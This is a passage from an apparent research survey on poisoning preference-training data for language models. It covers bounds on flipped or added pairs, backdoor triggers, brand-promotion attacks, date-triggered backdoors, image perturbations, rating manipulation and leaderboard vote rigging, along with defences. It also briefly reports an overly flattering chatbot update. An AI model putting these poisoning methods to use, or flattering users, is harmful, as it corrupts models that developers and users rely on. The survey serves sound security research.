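An attacker who posts new answers adds preference pairs without changing the existing labels. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, work out how many added pairs would force training to produce a target policy. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair with any feature difference.

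In the simplest case, the reward model is linear and there is no clean data, so only the $\lambda$ penalty pulls the weights away from the attacker's target $\omega^\dagger$. The attacker submits copies of one pair whose feature difference points along $\omega^\dagger$. If the target model scores the two answers $x$ points apart, each copy contributes $x/(1+e^x)$ towards holding the weights at the target. The contribution is small when the gap is tiny, and also when it is huge, because a model at the target already predicts the pair's label. It peaks at about 0.278, when the gap is about 1.28, so $\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2/0.278$ copies are enough. For weights with the same norm as those in the browser example, that is three copies.

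Clean data raises the number. For RLHF with a KL penalty and single-turn conversations, Nika and colleagues show that this many added pairs are enough, where $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs:

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278}$$

With $\|\omega^\dagger\|=1$, that is about seven poisoned pairs for every clean one. This is an upper bound, so an attacker might need far fewer. The upper bound for DPO also grows with the amount of clean data, $\beta$, and the distance between the cleanly trained weights and the target.

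Their lower bound for DPO is much weaker. Ignoring rounding and the attacker's tolerance, it is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{0.278} - \bar n$$

If $\lambda=1$ and the target is 10 units from the starting weights, this comes to about $360-\bar n$, so the bound rules out no attack size once the dataset has 360 clean pairs. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker must add pairs in proportion to the original dataset, but only the upper bounds grow with the dataset. The claim is probably still right for log-linear DPO, because an added pair contributes a gradient of norm at most $2\beta$, so the minimum count for flips applies to added pairs too.

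Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to RLHF, as the target moves away from the starting model. They base this on the ratio of the lower bound for DPO to the upper bound for RLHF. For a dataset of 160,800 pairs and $\lambda=1$, the ratio is positive only if the target is more than about 212 units away. They argue that real targets are far from the starting model, but I would not choose between the methods on this basis.

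An added pair is also weaker than a flip, because a flip both removes an honest label and inserts a false one. At the attacker's target in the browser example, removing the honest label on pair 1 supplies 65% of the flip's effect, and inserting the false one supplies the other 35%. An attacker who can only add pairs would need about three reversed copies of pair 1 to match one flip.

### Different labels, same model

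In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka and colleagues study how few labels a dishonest labeller can flip to produce a given reward model. Let $p_i$ be the share of labels on pair $i$ that favour its first answer, and $d_i$ the feature difference between the first answer and the second. With fixed features, the labels affect the trained reward model only through the sum $\sum_i p_i d_i$, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. If two pairs each have a difference of (0, −1) and a third has (0, −2), flipping the third pair's label has the same effect as flipping the labels of the other two.

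An attacker can therefore take any planned attack and search for labels that give the same sum with the least corruption. If labels can take fractional values, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The reduction in corruption is larger when pairs far outnumber features, because more sets of labels then share a sum. On synthetic data, reductions appeared once there were roughly five times as many pairs as features. With a richer set of fixed features, the attack needs at least as much corruption, and possibly more.

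The researchers tried this on an existing attack that flips 5% of the training labels to make a model's answers longer. They trained three language models with DPO:

| Dataset | Pairs | Reduction in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | None |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 8–13% |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 20–30% |

At best, then, the attack needed about 3.5% of the labels instead of 5%, but it also had a smaller effect. In that best case, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the original attack made answers 55% longer and the reduced one made them 27% longer. The theory guarantees an identical reward model only when features are fixed and labels can be fractional, and this experiment met neither condition.

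### How far the assumptions hold

Real preference training usually changes the features as well as the final weights. Yang and colleagues show that a flip then still shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. But this amount changes as the model trains. Flips that cancel the gradient at the target make it a point where training could stop, but they don't guarantee that training will reach it. For RLHF, the shift stays constant if the reward model is linear, but the proof doesn't cover training the language model against that reward model.

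Kusaka and colleagues calculated the flips as if the features were fixed and then trained the whole model, so their experiment is some evidence that the linear analysis is still useful when the features can change. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and analyzes the poison's effect over several training steps without assuming fixed features. The error term in its guarantee grows with the square of the number of steps, so the guarantee is most informative for short training runs.

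All three main papers also assume a well-informed attacker, since computing $g^\dagger$ requires every pair in the dataset, the feature function and the training settings. This assumption is realistic for a public dataset and an open-weight model but not for a company's private data, though an attacker might approximate that data with similar public data. Defenders can use the same mathematics to calculate, before training starts, how much each flip would matter. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* builds a training method on this calculation.

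Finally, the dataset is fixed. The attacker sees all the clean data before making changes, and nobody collects more afterwards. A developer who keeps gathering feedback dilutes old poison but also gives the attacker new chances to add more. The amount of poison needed also depends on the training method. For a different post-training method, *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves that an attacker needs to control on the order of √n preferences per round, where n is the dataset size. This number grows more slowly than the dataset.

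### An outsider who cannot pick the pairs

Someone who can only write to a source corpus is in a much weaker position than any of these attackers. There are about 100 million ways to choose seven pairs out of 50, and a forum voter doesn't know which pairs the developer will draw. The small flip counts that the algorithms find are therefore an attacker's best case. The impossibility certificates still apply to voters, because they cover every possible set of $K$ flips, including sets chosen blindly, but they don't cover people who add new answers.

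However, an outsider probably wants less than the theory assumes. In the papers, the attacker's goal is a model that matches a complete target policy. Someone promoting a browser needs to shift only one of the model's preferences, and many different models would meet that goal.

The gradient formula also shows what happens when planted answers land on both sides. Suppose each planted answer differs from its rival by the same $d$, and the current model prefers the planted answer with probability $p$. A pair in which it is chosen contributes a gradient of $-\beta(1-p)d$, and a pair in which it is rejected contributes $+\beta p d$. If the pipeline marks the planted answer as chosen in a share $s$ of the pairs, the average is

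$$-\beta\,(s-p)\,d$$

Training on these pairs therefore raises the model's preference for the planted answers while $p$ is below $s$, and lowers it once $p$ is above $s$. An even split between chosen and rejected can still do harm. If the model initially prefers such answers only 20% of the time, the 250 evenly split pairs in the first section's example push that preference upward as strongly as 75 deliberate flips of pairs with the same feature difference. The push weakens as the preference approaches 50%, and honest pairs that favor the other answers would stop it sooner.

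In a vote-based pipeline, $s$ depends on how other readers vote. In Yan and colleagues' medical pipeline, web material goes only into the chosen answer, so $s$ is 1 for any planted claim that gets through, and this ceiling disappears. The theory can't give a realistic value for $s$ or for the share of planted text that reaches the dataset.

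## Experiments that insert or relabel preference pairs

The theory mostly assumes that a model's features stay fixed and that the attacker has a fully specified target model. Experiments drop both assumptions. Researchers take a public preference dataset, alter some of its pairs or add new ones in a known proportion, train a language model on the result and check its outputs.

### Dishonest labellers

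Two experiments from 2023 cast the attacker as a labeller who marks the wrong answer on purpose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model's answers longer, which raises the bill wherever companies charge by the token. (This Wang is not the one who led WorldPM.) Their method, RankPoison, picks the labels to flip in three steps:

1. Keep only the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so that a flip rewards length.
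2. Score both answers with a clean reward model and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, up to a quarter of the dataset. Flipping a near-tie does little harm to what the model learns about safety.
3. Among those, flip the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The researchers used RLHF to train LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, on the harmlessness labels of a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs. RankPoison's label flips raised the average answer length from 63 tokens to 86. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when the researchers skipped RankPoison's last two steps and flipped labels at random. Two models that tend to write answers of the same length would score roughly 50%, so random flipping had little effect on length. A separate classifier judged 13.7% of answers harmful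 after random flips, compared with 9.9% after RankPoison and 7.4% for the clean model. At a poison ratio of 1%, RankPoison had no advantage over random flips.

The effect was larger for a more conspicuous habit. When the researchers flipped 5% of the labels to favor answers with more exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of pairs with the highest training loss and retrained. The share of longer answers fell only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and the share of harmful answers rose to 12.0%. So much of the poison probably survived because the second step of the attack selects pairs whose answers get similar scores from a reward model. If the scores are 0.2 apart, the loss is 0.60 with the true label and 0.80 with the flipped one, and a loss of 0.80 is not unusual in a dataset full of honest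 disagreement. The attacker needs to see the whole dataset to find such pairs, but an ordinary labeller sees only the pairs they label.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assume a labeler who also writes prompts. The labeler asks for something harmful, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The aim is to create a universal backdoor, where the same word unlocks harmful answers to any request. The researchers simulated this on about 42,500 pairs that Anthropic had collected to teach harmlessness, adding the word to some of the prompts and flipping the labels on those pairs. The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which is how often it scored the less harmful answer higher.

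| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or about 212, is already enough to make the reward model favor the harmful answer when the trigger is present. A developer who tests the model on ordinary prompts sees nothing wrong at any poisoning ratio.

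The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned the backdoor only when about 5% of the pairs were poisoned. That is roughly 2,100 pairs, or about as many as two labellers in a team of 40 would produce. The difference arises in the reinforcement learning stage, where the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer to a triggered prompt only after the language model generates one, and the attacker can't supply that answer. The attack also requires the developer to reuse the labellers' prompts in that stage, because otherwise the trigger never appears there. Rando and Tramèr explicitly assume this, and also that nobody checks the labels.

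A poisoning ratio of 3% was enough either when all the poisoned examples concerned a single harmful topic or when the developer made two passes over the prompts instead of one. Two passes at 3% expose the model to poisoned prompts more often than one pass at 5%, but they produced a weaker backdoor. This suggests that the proportion of poisoned data matters more than how often the model is trained on it.

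The 5% threshold does not hold in general. Pathmanathan and colleagues reported in 2024 that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs is enough to plant a backdoor through DPO if the attacker selects which pairs to poison. In DPO, the model doesn't have to generate the harmful answer itself during training, because the pair already contains it. Selection doesn't always help, though. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations, their reward models were corrupted about as much as when the conversations were chosen at random.

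### Praise and blame for a named subject

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) targeted something closer to a model's values than a secret word or a longer answer. Its attacks tried to make a model praise or disparage a named subject to every user, without any trigger. The six subjects were Coca-Cola, Shell, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and the antifascist movement Antifa, which made 24 attacks across two attitudes and two datasets.

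One dataset was Stanford's Reddit-derived SHP. The attacker adds pairs to it and leaves the existing ones alone. To write the planted answers, the researchers had PaLM 2, a Google model, rewrite the best reply to a question so that it mentioned the subject with the wanted attitude. They then built three kinds of pair:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Number added | Lesson for the reward model |
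|---|---|---|---|
| Mention with the wanted attitude | A reply the dataset already marks as rejected | 2,000 | Mentioning the subject is good |
| Mention with the wanted attitude | Mention with the opposite attitude | 750 | The attitude matters |
| A reply the dataset already marks as rejected | Mention with the opposite attitude | 750 | A poor reply beats the wrong attitude |

The pairs that contain the opposite attitude are necessary. When the researchers trained the reward model on only the first kind of pair, it gave high scores to any mention of the subject, and it ranked the best original reply above a mention with the wrong attitude 2% of the time. With all three kinds, it did so 71% of the time.

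The 3,500 added pairs are 1% of the 349,000 in the dataset, and this is the figure people usually quote. But the 2,000 answers the attacker wanted also went into supervised fine-tuning, which uses one answer per question, and there they made up 5.1% of the data. In the second dataset, a 44,000-pair part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, poisoned examples made up 4.6% of the pairs and 2.3% of the fine-tuning data.

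The 3-billion-parameter reward model learned quickly. On SHP, the poisoned versions scored the planted answer above the original best reply 89.8% of the time on average, compared with 64.7% for a clean reward model, so the poison accounts for about 25 points. On HH-RLHF the increase was much larger, from 22.2% to 87.8%.

### How repeated training amplifies the effect

The 11-billion-parameter language model then went through three rounds of Best-of-N training. In each round, it wrote 32 answers to every training prompt, the reward model scored them, and the language model trained to imitate the highest-scoring one, as in supervised fine-tuning.

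If 3% of the model's answers praise Shell, the chance that at least one of 32 answers does so is $1 - 0.97^{32}$, or 62%. With a reward model that always picks such an answer when there is one, 62% of the next round's training examples would praise Shell. After one more round, nearly all of the examples would.

Actual growth was slower at first but eventually reached the same level. On HH-RLHF, the attack promoting refugees succeeded on 3.1% of test prompts after supervised fine-tuning, then on 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% over the three rounds. All six positive attacks on that dataset ended above 99%, and four of the six on SHP ended above 93%.

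Eighteen of the 24 attacks succeeded, though the bar was low: the planted answer only had to become more frequent and appear for at least 10% of prompts. Five of the six failures were attempts to spread a negative view. In the attack on Shell in the Reddit data, for example, the rate fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Amplification requires a reward model that reliably picks the planted answer and a language model that writes it often enough for the reward model to pick it. Every attack that started above 5.3% succeeded. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model chose the planted answer over the original at least 82.8% of the time.

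The attacks that had the largest effect would fail in practice because they are too easy to notice. If a model mentioned Pfizer in answer to nearly every question, including one about German bread, the first person to test it would see the problem. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest limiting the mentions to particular kinds of prompt, which they did not try.

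### Why detection failed, and what separation achieved

The reward models' accuracy on clean pairs was 72.6% before poisoning and 72.7% after, so the standard test doesn't reveal the poison. PaLM 2 wrote each planted answer by editing a real one, so the two are close in wording and meaning. The researchers conclude that filters that look for odd or clustered answers would miss the planted ones.

They inferred this from measurements of similarity and did not run a filter. Some of their own figures suggest the opposite, because the planted answers differed from the best replies in their mix of words about three times as much as the rejected replies did. Counting words might also work. If 2,000 answers to 39,000 varied questions all mention the same oil company, a developer who compares word frequencies with an older copy of the dataset has a fair chance of noticing. This would help less against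 an attacker who promotes an opinion that isn't tied to a particular name.

Separating the reward model's data from the fine-tuning data helped more. The researchers had a clean reward model choose among answers from the fully poisoned language model. After supervised fine-tuning, and again after the first round, the clean reward model picked few answers that mentioned the subject, even though such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. The clean model started choosing them only once most of the candidates mentioned the subject. A developer can therefore break the loop early and stop the growth by taking the reward model's data from a different source.

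This was a simulation, since nobody retrained the language model on the clean reward model's choices. It also assumes that the second source is clean, but someone who can post on one forum can usually post on another.

### Twenty-two models under the same attack

By 2025 it was still unclear how much these results depended on the model. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained with DPO.

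In the main test, the attacker edited 3% of HH-RLHF, about 4,800 pairs. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to insert a term (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into the chosen answer, and added a short, innocent-looking sentence to the end of the prompt as a trigger. Attack success is the share of triggered answers that mention the term, minus the share for a clean model. Averaged over the four terms, it ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, nearly all the models scored within two points of their clean versions.

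Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 31 at 7 billion and 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Results also varied by target within a single model. Llama-2-7b's triggered answers mentioned Trump 96 points more often than the clean model's answers did, but Tesla only 4 points more often.

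A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because a different trigger can change the score greatly. Llama-3-8b scored 5.6 points for Tesla with the standard trigger, but 96.6 at the same poison ratio with a trigger that fitted less naturally into the conversation. Yi-1.5-9b was more resistant in one respect, as mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than ten points even after five passes over the poisoned data.

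Fu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship, in which the logarithm of the name's frequency rises in a straight line with the ratio. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share of the pairs, so 3% is 0.03. They read this as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula suggests otherwise. With no poison it gives a frequency of 0.06%, at a ratio of 0.1% it gives 0.07%, and at 1% still only 0.25%. The big numbers come later, with 4.5% at a ratio of 3% and 79% at 5%. Exponential growth of this kind means that small doses do very little and that each further percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. The line also has to break somewhere. For Trump and Qwen-1.5-14b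 it passes 100% at a ratio of about 3.2%.

### Damaging one quality, and the choice of loss

The benchmark's other attack flips preference labels. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, scores each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The attacker selects pairs whose answers have similar overall scores but very different scores on one of these qualities, flips the labels so that the answer worse on that quality is preferred, and adds the trigger to the prompt. The flips cover 5% of the dataset, or 3,098 pairs. On triggered prompts, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points, on a scale where most clean models scored between 45 and 65. Honesty fell by at most 12 points.

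To test whether the training loss matters, the researchers ran a similar attack on Llama-2-7b with HH-RLHF and five different losses. They averaged the damage to helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Loss | How it differs from DPO | Average damage in points |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 30.0 |
| rDPO | Corrects for a known share of random label errors | 28.6 |
| SLiC-HF | Stops widening a gap that is big enough, and also imitates the chosen answer | 28.4 |
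| SimPO | Drops the reference model and adjusts for length | 27.6 |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers | 22.7 |

IPO resisted the poisoning best. DPO's loss keeps falling as the model pushes the chosen and rejected answers further apart, whereas IPO penalises the squared distance from a set gap, so a poisoned pair stops moving the model once it reaches that gap. However, IPO also changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts more than the other losses did. rDPO did poorly. It is designed to handle false labels, but it assumes that the errors are random, and this attacker chose them. These results come from one model, so the ranking could easily change on another.

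Three kinds of defence had very different results. Filtering the preference data for instruction-following cut the damage to Llama-3-8b's helpfulness from 48.0 points to 8.4, but discarded all except the top-rated 10% of the data. Llama Guard, a Meta model that screens answers for unsafe content, barely reduced the damage, to 47.5 points, presumably because an unhelpful answer isn't unsafe. In the name-dropping attack, further training to remove the backdoor cut Llama-3-8b's mentions of Trump on 8,552 test prompts from 7,397 to 18 with one method and to none with another. But the first method requires knowing the trigger and the second requires having the poisoned pairs, and a developer with either would have little need for these methods.

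In another test, which bears on the distinction between a backdoor and a change in values, the researchers put a year into every prompt. They kept the true labels for prompts marked 2022 or 2023 and poisoned those for prompts marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b then scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave an earlier year, 28 when it gave 2026 and 32 when it gave 2027, though neither 2026 nor 2027 had appeared in training. Many chatbots receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt, so a backdoor triggered by a date would affect all their users from then on, without further action by the attacker.

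### Preferences a model learns but does not act on

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) complicates the evidence on DPO. It studies an attacker who publishes a training dataset that contains a backdoor but also improves a model's score on a popular test, which gives developers a reason to use it. After supervised fine-tuning, small Qwen and Gemma models (3 and 4 billion parameters) showed the backdoor behaviour on 82% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a poison ratio of 2% to 10% of the source data, depending on the task.

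They then tried the attack with DPO. Test scores still rose, but the attack success rate was at most 30%. The models had learned the poisoned preferences, in that they ranked the attacker's answer above the alternative, but on new prompts they mostly wrote something else.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in what DPO rewards. In a hypothetical example of how this could happen, a model given a triggered prompt initially produces the attacker's answer once in a million tries and the honest answer once in a thousand. Training makes the attacker's answer ten times as likely and the honest answer a thousand times less likely. The attacker's answer is now ten times as likely as the honest one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.34. By any measure based on pairs, training has succeeded. But a user would still see the attacker's answer only once in 100,000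 tries, because the probability lost by the honest answer has gone to answers outside the pair. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it directly raises the probability of the target answer.

Results in PoisonBench support the same explanation. When Fu and colleagues moved their name-dropping poison from DPO to the supervised stage, success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 points on Microsoft's Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 on Llama-3-8b. Best-of-Venom is also consistent with this explanation, because each of its rounds ends with the model imitating the winning answer.

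DPO can still transmit poison, as it did with Qwen-1.5-14b (81.9 points). It is unclear why this happened there and not in the BenchDoor test. One plausible reason is that PoisonBench's planted answers are light edits of good answers, so the model already gives most of their text a reasonable probability and has to learn only where to insert a name. Wu and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so the 30% could shift with another random seed. The safest conclusion is that researchers can detect a poisoned preference by having a model rank pairs, but they need to examine its own answers to tell whether users would notice.

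### Correct labels, altered images

*DPOison-VL* (October 2026) describes an attack that changes only the pixels of the training images, by at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The text and labels stay correct, whereas each of the attacks described above leaves a false label, a stray name or an odd phrase that a careful reader could find.

In one experiment, the attacker prepares photographs of green traffic lights, each with a question asking what colour the light is. The chosen answer is always "green" and the rejected answer is always "red", so every label is correct. The attacker adds a faint pattern to each photograph, computed so that the training step on that pair resembles the step that would teach the model to call red lights green. Computing the pattern requires a copy of the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. The attacker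 then submits only the pairs with the largest predicted effect.

With poison equal to 2% of the clean training pairs, Qwen3-VL-2B went on to call red lights green in 98.0% of new, unaltered photographs. It still recognised 97.2% of green ones. Two comparisons, on the same model, show that the pattern does the work:

| Method | Red lights called green | Red cars called blue | Trump identified as Biden |
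|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in place of the pattern | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Flipped labels, images untouched | 98.5% | 64.0% | 83.8% |
| Crafted pattern, labels correct | 98.0% | 66.5% | 79.8% |

The poison ratio was 2% for the lights and the politicians and 5% for the cars. Correctly labelled poison worked about as well as poison with openly false labels, so rechecking every label would not protect a developer against it.

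These rates are much higher than BenchDoor's 30%, but the task is simpler. When a question about colour has only two likely answers, a model that comes to prefer one will usually give it, because almost all the probability lost by the other answer shifts to it. Text also has no real equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, since readers can see any edit to a word. An attacker working with text could still choose honestly labelled pairs whose side effects help the attack, but this experiment doesn't test that.

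### From small open models to frontier systems

Put side by side, the studies share most of their limits.

| Study | What the attacker controls | Model sizes | Poison ratio | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Labels | 7B, 13B | 5% of pairs | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels | 7B, 13B | 5% of pairs | Harmful answers after a secret word |
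| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole added pairs | 11B | 1% or 4.6% of pairs | 18 of 24 attacks spread praise or blame |
| Fu and colleagues | Edits to existing pairs | 0.5B to 32B | 3% of pairs | A name in 0.7 to 82 points more of the triggered answers |
| Wu and colleagues | A published dataset | 3B, 4B | 2–10% of source data (supervised runs) | 82–100% when supervised, at most 30% with DPO |
| *DPOison-VL* | Whole added pairs, with altered images | 1B to 8B | 2–5%, relative to clean pairs | Wrong answer on up to 98% of images |

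None of the models tested is close to the 2026 frontier, and several were already old when the experiments took place. PoisonBench also mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The results show no consistent trend with model size that could be extrapolated to the largest systems. The Qwen-2.5 and Llama-2 results point in opposite directions, and changing the trigger moved Llama-3-8b's result by 91 points. These experiments give no reason to think that frontier models are immune, but they can't be used to estimate the poison ratio that would compromise one.

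The absolute numbers are also small, mostly a few thousand pairs. The theory and Rando and Tramèr's two-pass test both suggest that the poisoned share matters, not the count. If so, poisoning 3% of a collection the size of WorldPM's 15 million pairs would require 450,000 pairs. A frontier model also goes through many further stages of training, and each might weaken or spread the poison.

A forum user could come closest to copying the attack in Best-of-Venom, because its planted answers are ordinary replies without a trigger, and its larger effects came from SHP, a dataset of Reddit votes, as well as from paid labels. On Reddit, the attacker would have to post 2,000 lightly edited copies of top replies, each with a plug for the same company, and get every one to outscore an earlier comment. Readers might well vote them down. The 750 pairs in which an existing reply beats one with the wrong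 attitude toward the company would be even harder to produce. SHP accepts a pair only if the winner is the later comment, so the attacker would have to post the losing reply before the other person had written theirs.

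## Experiments in which the attacker can only prompt and rate

A user of a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can prompt the model to produce the words they want, even though they can't edit a dataset or post an answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is enough to make a model repeat falsehoods to other people. The paper cites OpenAI's 2025 account of an overly flattering ChatGPT update as evidence that companies train on user ratings.

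### Two answers in one prompt

The attacker gives the model a true answer and a false one and asks it to pick one at random. The attacker then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one, and the developer later trains on these ratings. In a second version, the attacker adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt so that training ties the false answer more closely to that question.

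In these experiments, the attacker writes both candidate replies and the model only chooses between them, even though a person who only rates answers is not supposed to influence what they contain. Zephyr-7B, the small open-weight model that the researchers attacked, gave the planted answer 68% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

It might seem simpler to tell the model to repeat the false answer, but the rating would then teach it very little. The reason lies in the training loss, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single rated answers instead of preference pairs:

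$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a thumbs up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has a thumbs down}\end{cases}$$

Here $r=\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the ratio of new to old probability from the DPO loss. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one. In practice, the program estimates it from a small batch. The weight $\lambda_D$ sets how much a thumbs up counts, $\lambda_U$ sets how much a thumbs down counts, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the effect levels off. Training makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, compared with how far the model has drifted overall.

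Suppose a prompt leaves the model with only two possible answers and it gives the planted one with probability $p$. A thumbs up on the planted answer raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, since an answer that is already certain can't become more likely. But the attacker receives the planted answer in only a share $p$ of attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and falls to 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 1%. Also downvoting the other answer doubles the push and leaves the peak at 50%. All three models came within 13% of that peak.

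Hillel and colleagues explain this slightly differently, saying that the attack picks prompts for which $r$ starts near zero. But if training starts from the reference model, $r$ starts at zero for every answer, so this can't distinguish these prompts from others.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's influence in KTO shrinks towards zero as $r$ becomes very large or very negative, so ratings, including false ones, have little effect if they strongly contradict what the model has learned. At the start of training, however, a false rating has the same weight as a true one. The recommended settings can also increase an attacker's influence. If thumbs down outnumber thumbs up ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and $\lambda_U$ at 1, so each fake thumbs up counts for at least ten times as much as a thumbs down.

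### What 200 ratings changed

The main experiments used 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback. The attacks promoted invented animals, false financial news, and code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. In a multiple-choice test, the trained model chose between a true and a planted statement. In an open test, it answered a question in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the planted content appeared.

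| Attack | Planted option chosen | Planted content in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, with direct access to the dataset | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animals, by prompting and rating | 65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news, by prompting and rating | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code, by prompting and rating | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, by prompting and rating, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

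Before the attack, the model chose the statement about the invented animal 5% of the time. The attack raised this to 65%, or to 51% without the ordinary question at the end of the prompt. The figure for financial news overstates the attack's effect, because the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 86.7% instead of 80.7%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

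The open answers, which are what users see, are much weaker evidence for the attack. For invented animals and financial news, the model went back to its original answers even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 examples. With 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, planted content appeared in 16% of open answers. The poster gives rates of 11% for invented animals and 8% for financial news at large volumes.

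One likely reason for the gap is that the multiple-choice test resembles the attack. Both show the model the false statement and have it choose, so the model may have learned which option to pick without learning to bring up the claim unprompted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code carried over because it needs no new fact, only a setting the model already knows. Direct access gave 93% on open questions, so preference training can plant such claims. The obstacle seems to be the attacker's indirect prompt.

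The DPO row matters most for preference pairs, since KTO doesn't use them. The rate was 65% after KTO but 11% after DPO, only slightly above the 5% baseline. These effects are not comparable, although *LLM Hypnosis* calls them that and its ICLR 2026 abstract reports that they persist under both methods.

### Whether ordinary ratings drown out the attack

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of honest data. With 100 planted examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, 39 points above the baseline. They conclude that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data.

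This appears to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's finding that a backdoor needed a certain share of the pairs. The honest data may explain the difference. Rando and Tramèr's clean pairs taught the model to avoid harmful answers, which directly opposed the attack. UltraFeedback covers general requests, so few of its ratings would concern the planted headlines, and adding more of them doesn't undo the attack. Honest users who rated answers to the same financial questions would probably have more effect, but the experiment didn't include them. If this explanation is right, an obscure subject is a better target than a popular one.

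The ratings were also simulated. A script assembled the training examples from stored statements, and the researchers measured separately how often models produce the planted answer. They trained with KTO or DPO directly on these examples, without the filters that a company might use. Hundreds of prompts that ask for a random choice between two supplied sentences would be easy to find. The main results come from Zephyr alone, with a few planted subjects, and are weak evidence of how a much larger model would respond.

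### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor enters a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. Each vote for one of the answers produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The site's operators have released some of these conversations as preference data.

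An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that asking a model who it is usually works, but the leaderboard site discards votes if an answer names its model. Huang and colleagues therefore collected answers to fixed prompts from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on word counts. With the best prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the models with over 95% accuracy.

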